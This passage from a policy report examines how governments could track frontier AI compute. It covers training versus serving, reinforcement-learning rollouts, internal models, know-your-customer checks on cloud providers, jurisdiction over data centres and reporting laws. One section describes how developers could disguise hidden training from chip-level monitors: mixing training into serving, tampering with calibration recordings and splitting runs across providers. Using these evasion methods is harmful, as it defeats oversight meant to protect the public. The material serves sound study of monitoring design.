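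Serving also takes a large share of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving and half to research and development, which had taken the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of OpenAI's computing. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, according to figures from Epoch AI, so serving took about 40% of the total. Figures for two companies can't settle the wider disagreement about the industry's energy use.

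A rule about training can still be valuable when training takes 5% of the computing, because that 5% produces the model. But such a rule doesn't cover most of the experiments that lead to the next model, or anything that happens once a model is in use. Some of a model's ability now comes from the computing it does while in use. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it could reason for longer or try repeatedly. The number of chips is also becoming a poorer guide to how much work AI can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

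### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from serving. The stage in which the model attempts its tasks, called a rollout, runs on the same software that companies use to serve models. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that rollouts took 49% of the average step time on one workload and 58% on another with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that they take 70% of the computing when answers can run to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

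Developers increasingly use separate groups of chips for the rollouts and for adjusting the weights, which *RolloutPipe* (2026) describes as typical of modern systems. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) adds that large jobs increasingly combine several clusters. A provider that hosted only the rollouts could check its records and mistakenly report that the customer was serving a model.

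Some clues still distinguish rollouts from ordinary serving. The weights change after each round of training, so the rollout chips need regular updates from the training chips. They also run the same prompt several times, and no outside customers are waiting for the results. A provider that saw large files arriving on a schedule from another cluster would have good reason to ask about them. It's less clear that today's classifiers would detect this kind of training. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their ordinary training runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp didn't record any.

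Scher and Thiergart propose a physical restriction that would partly help. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text, which is enough for serving, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange in ordinary training. Rollouts would be a partial exception, because the finished attempts are only text and could leave easily, though the new weights would be slow to arrive.

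Reinforcement learning also makes estimates of computation based on bills less reliable, because it uses chips less efficiently. At 10% utilisation, within the range that Denain and Wu consider, the customer with 40,000 chips would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, less than a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. The same bill could therefore come from a run above the threshold or well below it. A rule also has to state whether rollouts count towards a training total. They probably should, since the developer generates them to change the weights.

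### Models that never leave the company

A model that only its developer's staff use is even harder to detect. If it works mainly on the company's own code, its cluster may exchange little data with the internet, which a provider could take as a sign of training. A good classifier might correctly identify the workload as serving, but the authority would still not know that the model was new.

There is often no independent provider to ask, because developers such as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have large computing fleets of their own. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider's duties should also apply to a company that supplies computing to itself, so that a developer can't avoid them by calling its use internal. This would at least require the company to keep records, but it would be reporting on itself.

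The law is also unsettled. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis which found that the EU AI Act applies to internally deployed systems, with narrow exceptions, but says the practical obligations for running such models are still undeveloped.

An authority would need to know when staff first used the model, how many copies they run and what the model can reach, such as the company's source code or its own weights. Chip records can help, at most, with the number of copies. But if the records showed a developer's chips doing far more serving than its public products could explain, the authority would have grounds to ask what the rest was for. To make the comparison, it would also need the developer's figures on public use of those products.

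### Mistakes, disguise and confidentiality

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when hidden training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier caught 98.9% of undisguised training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. Suppose a provider uses it to check 1,000 jobs declared as serving, of which ten are really training. The classifier would catch all or nearly all ten, but would also flag about 30 honest customers, so about three in four alarms would be wrong. Some honest work is especially likely to be mistaken for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that processing a large batch of requests offline can produce the same kind of regular power pattern.

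For this reason, an alarm should prompt questions before a report to the authorities. Heim and colleagues would limit checks to customers with enough hardware for frontier work and follow up uncertain cases. A monitor can also wait for repeated signs. Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is low for one chip, but 40,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour. A usable system would have to look for many chips behaving suspiciously together, as they would in a large training run.

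Deliberate disguise is a more serious problem. Rahman and Tajdari played both attacker and defender over five rounds, with the attacker trying tricks such as mixing small amounts of training into a stream of serving. When the attacker could study the classifier, detection rates for new tricks fell to between 43% and 87%. The results assume that nobody has tampered with the chip's readings. This is reasonable for a tenant who controls only the software on rented machines, but an owner could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

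But disguising training makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods slowed it by 28 to 69%. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, varying the amount of work in each training step was the most effective method. It hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the meter still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a small training experiment, the method needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. A company competing on cost would find that hard to accept. A government that badly wanted a secret model might accept it, and Scher and Thiergart think classification from outside signals would probably be difficult against a state.

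Kimpson instead records what the declared work looks like on a chip and flags anything else, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every trick. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among serving, typically within three seconds. But the recordings are a weak point. When about 90 seconds of training was added to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, one kind of hidden training escaped detection completely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong.

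A developer could also split a training run among several providers, so that each saw only a modest job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers this hard to detect unless providers share information. Each provider would need to report how fast a customer was computing as well as how much computation it had used so far, because the total at any one provider might never reach the threshold.

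The confidentiality objection grows stronger as more information is shared. The readings used by Rahman and Tajdari contain no text, weights or training data, which largely answers the objection if the only question is whether a chip is training. More detailed signals can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered model designs and weights from physical emissions, and other research that reconstructed users' text from records of which parts of a model were active. Logging those same parts is one of the two mechanisms that *Beyond Training* places two to three years away, so it could expose conversations it was supposed to leave private. For most purposes, an authority could ask for totals, such as the number of copies and the volume of requests, rather than individual conversations.

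## Who controls a facility

Different companies, sometimes in different countries, may hold different kinds of control over a facility, so an authority may know that a site is training a frontier model but not know which company to contact.

| Form of control | What its holder can do | What a government could order |
|---|---|---|
| Property (land, buildings or chips) | Lease, sell, or take hardware away when a contract ends | Disclose the leases, halt a sale, end a contract |
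| Daily operation | Cut power or cooling, disconnect machines, let people in | Keep logs, admit inspectors, shut down a hall |
| Use of the chips | Start, change and stop jobs | Declare what is running, stop a particular job |
| Possession of the weights | Copy the model, run it elsewhere, delete it | Secure the model or withdraw it |
| Legal reach | Issue orders, fine companies, seize property | Nothing, except through its own courts or a treaty |

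A company that runs a data centre can cut the power, but that stops every job in the data hall, including other customers' work. A tenant can stop a single training run without affecting anything else. A landlord who owns only the land and the building may have no right to enter the rooms where the chips are.

Closing a site doesn't withdraw the models it was running, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run them on other suitable chips.

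### Abilene and Memphis

Crusoe built the Abilene site, Oracle owns the chips there, and OpenAI uses them. An order to OpenAI would be the most precise, because OpenAI can stop a particular training run. As the developer, it can also withdraw a model from other sites. If OpenAI refused to comply, a government could order Oracle to cut off OpenAI's access to the chips, which Oracle could presumably do. That would stop the work only at Abilene, and OpenAI could restart from a saved copy on chips it rents elsewhere. An order to switch off the electricity would have to go to the company that runs the electrical plant. That company can't be identified just from who owns and uses the chips, so a register with a single "owner" field could leave it out.

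The legal position is simpler. All three companies are American and the site is in Texas, so the US government can act as both the host state and the companies' home state.

SpaceXAI shares the chips at Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, with Cursor and Anthropic, so cutting the power would stop work for all three. The government could instead order SpaceXAI to suspend only Anthropic's access, but SpaceXAI is a competitor and might go further than necessary. It would probably be better to order Anthropic to stop first and turn to SpaceXAI only if that failed.

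### Renting through intermediaries

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a large model on American chips that it isn't allowed to buy. It sets up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia. The subsidiary rents computing from a reseller, which rents it from an American cloud company with a data centre in the region. The cloud company lists the reseller as its customer, and the reseller lists the subsidiary. The developer may not appear in either company's records, although its engineers run the jobs and end up with the weights.

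This kind of remote rental is generally legal. The law firm Freshfields' briefing *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (July 2026) explains that American export rules cover the movement of controlled items such as chips, and here the chips don't move. Data centres in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East have built businesses on such rentals. However, remote access to controlled technology, as opposed to computing time, can count as an export, and Americans may need a licence to support certain activities.

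Renting out chips through the cloud could in principle give a government more control than selling them. An exporter can't recall a chip or see what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud company can measure a customer's use and cut it off at any time. Heim and Egan (2023) made this argument to the US Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they expected to send business to less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own technology. They preferred to restrict large-scale access for companies on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist, and to extend the restrictions if new models proved dangerous. Any such control depends on the cloud company knowing who its customers are.

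### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to check who their customers are, to make money laundering harder. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI computing. The companies would do the checks, and a new unit in the Commerce Department would supervise.

The check begins when a customer's estimated computing, based on its bill, approaches a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. They estimate that a customer training with 10²⁶ operations over 60 days would need about 48,000 H100s, at a cost of at least $350 million in 2023. If the provider counted the chips at their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the warnings would come on days 12 and 19, and the customer would reach the threshold on day 24. The provider would know earlier,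 because a customer has to negotiate an order of that size in advance. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

Next, the provider records who the customer is. The record includes the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, directors and tax number or equivalent. It also includes the full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of senior staff and beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. The 25% test alone would be easy to avoid, since five investors could hold 20% each, so identifying the owners depends heavily on how well the provider can judge who has substantial control.

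The provider then checks these details against official registries at home and abroad. It also asks in general terms what the computing is for and, where relevant, investigates anyone the customer sublets to.

After the contract begins, the provider also looks for unexpected increases in computing and for use that doesn't match the stated purpose, such as training by a customer who said it was serving a model. It keeps records of the large requests it grants and refuses.

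Finally, the provider reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible triggers include:

- a match with an American sanctions or export blacklist;
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern;
- internet addresses in such a country, or large amounts of data going to or from it;
- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for far more computing than today's leading models need.

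The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service if the customer had broken the rules.

In the Southeast Asian example, the check might fail at the reseller. The American cloud company would know its direct customer, but it would depend on the reseller to identify the subsidiary honestly and on a foreign registry to show who owned it. The other triggers might still work, although engineers can hide their internet addresses. A new subsidiary with no business of its own would have more trouble explaining where it got $350 million.

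Customers could also split their work among several providers to stay below the threshold. Bank customers similarly split transactions when American banks had to report any above $10,000. Egan and Heim want providers to compare their lists of customers, possibly using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common. Competition law might restrict this, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. In their comment to the Commerce Department, they also recommend collecting figures every six months on how much computing each region rents, because a sudden rise in small rentals could be a sign of splitting.

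The main objection is cost. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial companies in the US and Canada spent $56.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They reply that banks deal with vast numbers of customers and transactions, while only a few developers would cross a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This was convincing in 2023, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A check that started at that threshold would now miss important training runs, and a lower threshold would cover more customers and cost more.

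The scheme would also need enforcement. American regulators neglected the banks' reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and many banks ignored them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

### What became of the American proposals

The US government has been working on such checks since January 2021, when President Trump, responding to foreign cyberattacks, ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for users of American cloud services. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also told Commerce to propose that providers report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks, and that foreign resellers identify their own customers.

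The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which Commerce published in January 2024, proposed a rule that relies on the 2021 order. It was separate from Commerce's proposal on reporting large clusters. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the Secretary of Commerce could have banned particular customers or whole jurisdictions, or set conditions for them.

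The proposal seems to have stalled. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, though not his own order of 2021. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A bill from June 2026 suggests little had changed since. It would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but would not require them to, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Commerce also planned a new framework for deploying American AI technology abroad but withdrew that rule in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

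Congress has concentrated on export controls instead. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud services as exports, and that the Act would let it require licences for remote access and punish violations. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) notes that an earlier version passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate. The House passed the new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. As of July, the Senate had not voted on it, and Freshfields thought Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

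That bill now includes a similar provision. A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December 2026. According to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, the provision would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. It was not yet law when *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week.

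A licence requirement would have some of the effect of a know-your-customer law, because a provider can't tell whether it needs a licence without finding out who is using the chips. But it would cover only foreign users, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would also have given the government information about American developers renting American chips in the United States.

The defence bill also includes tracking requirements for exported chips, and Nvidia has acted before the vote. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for American government audits. Tracking helps against smuggling but does little about the Southeast Asian subsidiary, because those chips would be where the cloud company said they were.

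### Reaching a site through its operator

A government normally has authority over what happens on its own territory, and some authority over its citizens and companies abroad. An American company that runs a data centre in another country therefore gives the US government a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for claiming authority it would otherwise lack. The United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

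*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, estimated how far such hooks extend. The researchers used an AI search tool to check whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear, recorded 26 details of each project and reviewed the entries manually. By the autumn of 2024 they had identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion.

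Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (in China or abroad) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
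| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Foreign companies ran about 53% of the sites by value, and American companies ran nearly all of that share. A country that builds a data centre at home to be independent may still have it run by a foreign company that is subject to another government's laws.

Richardson and colleagues then estimated the total American reach. They took a figure of 54% for the share of the world's computing capacity inside the United States and added the American-operated share of the rest:

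0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76%.

This estimate could be too low or too high. It counts every unidentified operator as non-American. If American companies ran the same share of those sites as of the identified ones, about 75%, the total would rise to 88%. But the researchers acknowledge that they had little information on China, where American operators are less common. The figure of 0% for Chinese-run AI investment is surely a gap in the data, since Z.ai alone has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt site. The 54% also comes from a survey of hyperscale data centres, the giant sites of the big cloud and internet companies, rather than a count of AI chips.

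The study also defines "operator" broadly, counting any company that either runs the data centre or provides cloud services there. These are different kinds of control, and a company that only looks after the building can't suspend an individual customer. The 76% is therefore best read as the share of computing where the US government might have a company to contact, though that company may not be able to do what the government wants.

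### Building frontier sites abroad

These questions became more pressing in May 2025, when President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings sets out four security concerns about such projects.

The first is theft or sabotage. A frontier site holds chips, software, training data and weights in one place, and a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee could steal the weights or secretly tamper with a model. Brookings regards sites used to develop models as especially sensitive, including those that serve models only to the developer's own researchers.

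Host governments also have legal powers, which may let them make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Even close allies' laws don't always suit American interests.

Dependence is another concern, because moving a large data centre is slow and expensive, and a host government could use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it doesn't expect AI data centres to become as concentrated.

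The last concern is physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire suppression systems that caused water damage. Stronger buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones, so no agreement with the host country can guarantee a site's safety.

Brookings argues that the US government should decide which kinds of AI work can go to which countries, and on what conditions, not that American companies should keep all frontier AI at home. A site that serves an older model to local users, for instance, puts much less at risk than one that holds the only large cluster training the next model.

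### When two states give conflicting orders

Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which also depends on enforcement, international agreements and whether the company cooperates. An American order to an American operator is most likely to work when the host government agrees with it or doesn't care.

Suppose the US government orders an American cloud company to stop running a model at a site in the Gulf, and the host government orders it to continue. The company could probably carry out the US order from its headquarters by closing accounts, withdrawing software support and deleting weights it can reach remotely. The host could respond by fining the local subsidiary, detaining staff or seizing the building. Seizing the building would give it the chips and electricity, but to keep the model running it would also need engineers and a usable copy of the weights.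 If the company had encrypted the weights and kept the keys in the United States, the host might have to load a different model, such as one with public weights. The US government could therefore end the company's cooperation fairly reliably, but it couldn't be sure of stopping AI work at the site.

If the host government wants the site to stop and Washington wants it to continue, the host has the advantage. It can order the local utility to cut the site's power or send police to do it, and Washington could not restore the power by instructing the company. The company could only move the work elsewhere, if it had a copy of the weights and enough spare chips.

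Conflicts over information are probably more common. The US government might demand that a company identify a customer in a country whose privacy law forbids the disclosure. The company would then have to break one law or the other, and even very good know-your-customer records don't help an authority that can't obtain them. Richardson and colleagues expect that governments would usually have to negotiate such claims, as they have done over the CLOUD Act, the American law on data stored abroad. Negotiation takes time, so the two governments would need to agree before an emergency on who could order what.

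A home government can also weaken its control over data centres by exercising it. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States imposed checks alone, customers might go to providers in less regulated countries, and American companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners not subject to American rules. Such a transfer would not require moving any chips.

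## What governments require to be reported

An official responsible for the Abilene site would want to know its location, capacity, owner and tenant, which Epoch AI has published. The official would also want to know what OpenAI is using the chips for, and who could interrupt the work and how. For many sites, a government would depend on laws that require companies to report even the first four facts.

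The table compares eight reporting regimes on these facts. None explicitly requires anyone to report how a site's work can be interrupted, and none explicitly requires a data centre's owner to name its tenants.

| Regime | Status, December 2026 | Location | Capacity | Owner | Tenant | Use | Means of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Holder of the cluster | No | From developers, separately | No |
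| US Commerce proposal | Never took effect | If asked | Above threshold; details if asked | Holder of the cluster | If asked | From developers, separately | If asked |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | No | No | Risks of internal use | No |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament; back in the Lords on 7 December | Operator's address | Above threshold | Operator only | No | No | No |
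| EU AI Act | In force | No | No | No | No | Training of very large models | No |
| EU energy reporting | In force | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Type of data centre | No |
| China, generative AI rules | In force | No | No | No | No | Public services | No |
| China, energy review | In force | Yes | Expected energy use | Company building the site | No | Purpose of the project | No |

"If asked" means that officials could have put the question to a company, although the rule didn't mention it.

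### The American order and the proposed rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it. This requirement came closest to a federal register of AI facilities. Developers of powerful models separately had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities.

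On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to, according to the Federal Register notice of a rule that its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that September. The survey could reach only companies that officials already knew about, whereas the proposed rule would have required companies to come forward themselves.

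Under that rule, a company would have had to email the Bureau each quarter if it was training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months of the notice's due date. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop sending notices.

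The six-month forecast was the most useful part of the proposal, because officials would usually have heard about a big cluster before anyone switched it on. But they could still have learned of a sudden change of plan only after training had finished. If a company decided on 16 April to rent an existing cluster at the threshold and started training on 1 May, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days and finish by the end of the month. The company's next notice would be due on 15 July, and its answers to the Bureau's questions might not arrive until mid-August.

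The proposal required less information about facilities than the order behind it did. The Bureau's questions had to cover training activities, security, possession of the weights, safety tests and other risks to national security. This list left out the location and capacity of clusters, which the order required companies to report, as well as tenants and any means of shutting a cluster down. The Bureau could have added these topics, because the list was open-ended. At Abilene, Oracle would presumably have reported the chips and OpenAI its training runs, and officials would have had to ask where the runs took place to connect the two.

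The duty would also have covered some foreign operations of American companies. It applied to companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. The definition did not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so a company that used one to build a data centre in the Gulf could have argued that it had nothing to report.

### The legal basis and the revocation

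Congress had passed no law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Act lets the government require reports and inspect records and premises, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau already used this authority to survey particular industries.

The Bureau therefore had to show that its questions about AI served national defence. In its Federal Register notice, it said that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and security software already use AI, and predicted that American industry will have to build the most capable models into military products to keep up with other countries. It concluded that the government needed to know which companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use, and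 whether enemies could use them to develop weapons. The Bureau could also point to the Act's broad definition of national defence, which includes homeland security and help for critical infrastructure.

Critics of the order objected that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for the armed forces, not to supervise a technology that companies mostly sell to civilians. An ordinary industry survey ends, but these reports would have continued for as long as a company stayed above the thresholds. A count of large clusters fits the Act quite well, because computing capacity is an industrial resource, much like steel or shipyards, but tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers are harder to describe as a study of industrial capacity.

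No court settled the question. The Bureau could not have relied on judges to favour its interpretation, because the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous laws.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation. Three days later, Trump ordered agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The proposed rule never took effect, and nothing equivalent appears to have replaced it. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, though, so a later president could try to use it the same way if Congress keeps renewing the necessary powers.

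### Bills in Congress and state laws

Three federal proposals would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law when the newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations of advanced models, and their main provisions concern models and their developers.

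A regulator that evaluates a model could also ask where the developer trained it and where it is running. The SAFE AI Act would make this easier by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. But the evaluators would learn about facilities only through developers the government had already identified. If an unknown developer rented a large cluster through an intermediary, evaluators at other companies would probably not notice.

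In Congress, the more direct proposals for facility reporting come from people worried about electricity and the environment. The Barragán and Beyer bill in the House and S.5054 in the Senate could each give the government a better list of large sites, but neither is meant to show which frontier models those sites train or run.

State laws also concentrate on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The requirement to report on internal use is unusual because most reporting rules apply only when a company releases a model.

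Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A report to the office must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to name the data centre, the owner of the chips or anyone who could cut off the model's computing power. A Californian official who read a report about a dangerous model in use at OpenAI would still have to find out that some of the chips running it were in Texas and belonged to Oracle.

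New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly sets safety and incident-reporting duties for developers without creating a register of the data centres they use.

### Registration in the United Kingdom

Britain is building its register almost from scratch. When a House of Commons committee debated the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 5 February 2026, Ben Spencer, the opposition's spokesman on science and technology, pointed out that other essential services have no equivalent duty to send their details to a regulator. His explanation was that the government "currently have limited information about the data centre sector", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026), a record of the debate. This is not an official admission, but it is plausible. Data centres don't even have their own industrial classification in British statistics, which makes their economic impact hard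 to measure.

The UK government expects the country to need around 6 GW of data centre capacity by 2030, about three times the 2 GW or so it has now. That present capacity is less than twice the IT power of the Colossus 2 site in Memphis. The government has chosen five "AI Growth Zones", areas that can support data centres of more than 500 MW.

Clause 13 of the bill would give data centre operators three months from their designation to send Ofcom their names, addresses and contact details. Designation would be automatic for data centres that meet the capacity thresholds, and for existing ones the three months would begin when the relevant clause takes effect. Ofcom would have to keep a list of operators, who would have to report any change to their details within seven days. The American proposal would require only quarterly updates, but they would cover far more information.

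Spencer told the committee that the required information includes the operator's address and the names of its directors. Neither speaker in the debate mentioned the address of each site, its exact capacity, its chips or its customers. An operator with a head office in London and a large AI facility in Northumberland might therefore appear in the register mainly as a London company. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list separate powers to require information, so Ofcom could probably find out more by asking. But officials have to know what to ask and whom, and they should work that out before an emergency.

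A company that rents out computing in somebody else's building may belong on a different register. Clause 14 covers digital service providers, which include cloud companies, and managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. Both would register with the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, which would share its registers with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Digital service providers would also have to describe their services. At a site arranged like Abilene, Ofcom might have the name of the company that ran the building and the Information Commission the name of the cloud company, but neither duty would give either regulator the name of the AI developer.

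Operators would need much of the missing information anyway to comply with the bill. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that a data centre operator would have to report a significant incident to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. It would then have to identify the customers probably affected and keep them informed, which requires an up-to-date customer list. Sending Ofcom the names of the largest customers would therefore take little extra work, although some would be cloud companies or resellers rather than developers.

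A new site with a cluster at the American threshold could complete three runs of 10²⁶ operations in the three months before its operator had to register. Officials would have learned about such a large site long before that from planning applications and grid connections, but they would not necessarily have known who was going to use it.

Late in the bill's passage, the government proposed something closer to AI oversight. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent their recurrence, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same amendment in much broader terms, as giving ministers wide discretion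 to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith objects that Parliament would have very little time to examine these powers.

Smith explains that the amendment would let the government treat an AI model and its developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used the model. This would connect a model to a site, but not in the way an overseer of frontier AI needs. A data centre might use one model to manage its cooling while a tenant in the next hall trained a far more capable one. The amendment might cover the cooling model because it would be a supplier's product, whereas the tenant's model would belong to a customer.

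The bill left the House of Commons on 16 June 2026 and went through committee in the House of Lords at the start of September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the Lords would consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. The bill was therefore not yet law at the start of December, and its wording could still change.

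Even with the bill in place, Britain would have no dedicated law on frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published that November, warns that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, depends on voluntary cooperation. It identifies ten gaps in the country's framework, including no legal right to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting and no adequate controls on training and internal deployment. The report doesn't list ignorance of where frontier models run as a separate gap, though controlling training or internal deployment would be hard without that information.

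Singapore has chosen licences instead of a simple register. Lee reports that the regulator can fine companies up to 1 million Singapore dollars or 10% of their turnover in the country. A licence gives the regulator more leverage than a register would, because an operator that withholds information has more to lose.

### Two sets of reports in the European Union

The European Commission already receives information about both models and data centres, but it comes from different companies under different laws.

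Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or of knowing that it will. The duty applies to models offered in the EU wherever the developer trained them, so it covers American and Chinese companies with no data centre in Europe.

The developer must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under the Act, this documentation must include the amount of computation used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, but it needn't give the data centre's address. For the largest models, the Act also requires developers to protect the model's physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, which gives the AI Office a good reason to ask where it is. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August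 2026.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a 2024 regulation require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report once a year to a European database. They report their name, municipality, owner, operator, floor area, installed power, energy and water consumption, and data traffic. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, 500 kilowatts would run about 600 H100-equivalents, so the threshold includes sites far too small for ordinary frontier training. However, operators don't have to list their customers or the models those customers run.

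An official might try to connect a model to a site through its energy use. A cluster at the American threshold, with 81 MW of computing hardware, would use about

81 MW × 29 days × 24 hours ≈ 56,000 megawatt-hours

to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the developer did this in January 2026 at a European site with 200 MW of IT power, running at 70% of capacity on average. The site's computing hardware would use about 1.2 million megawatt-hours over the year, so the training run would account for less than 5%. The annual report, due in May 2027, would contain only the total. Many sites could have supplied that much electricity, and the developer might have trained the model outside Europe altogether.

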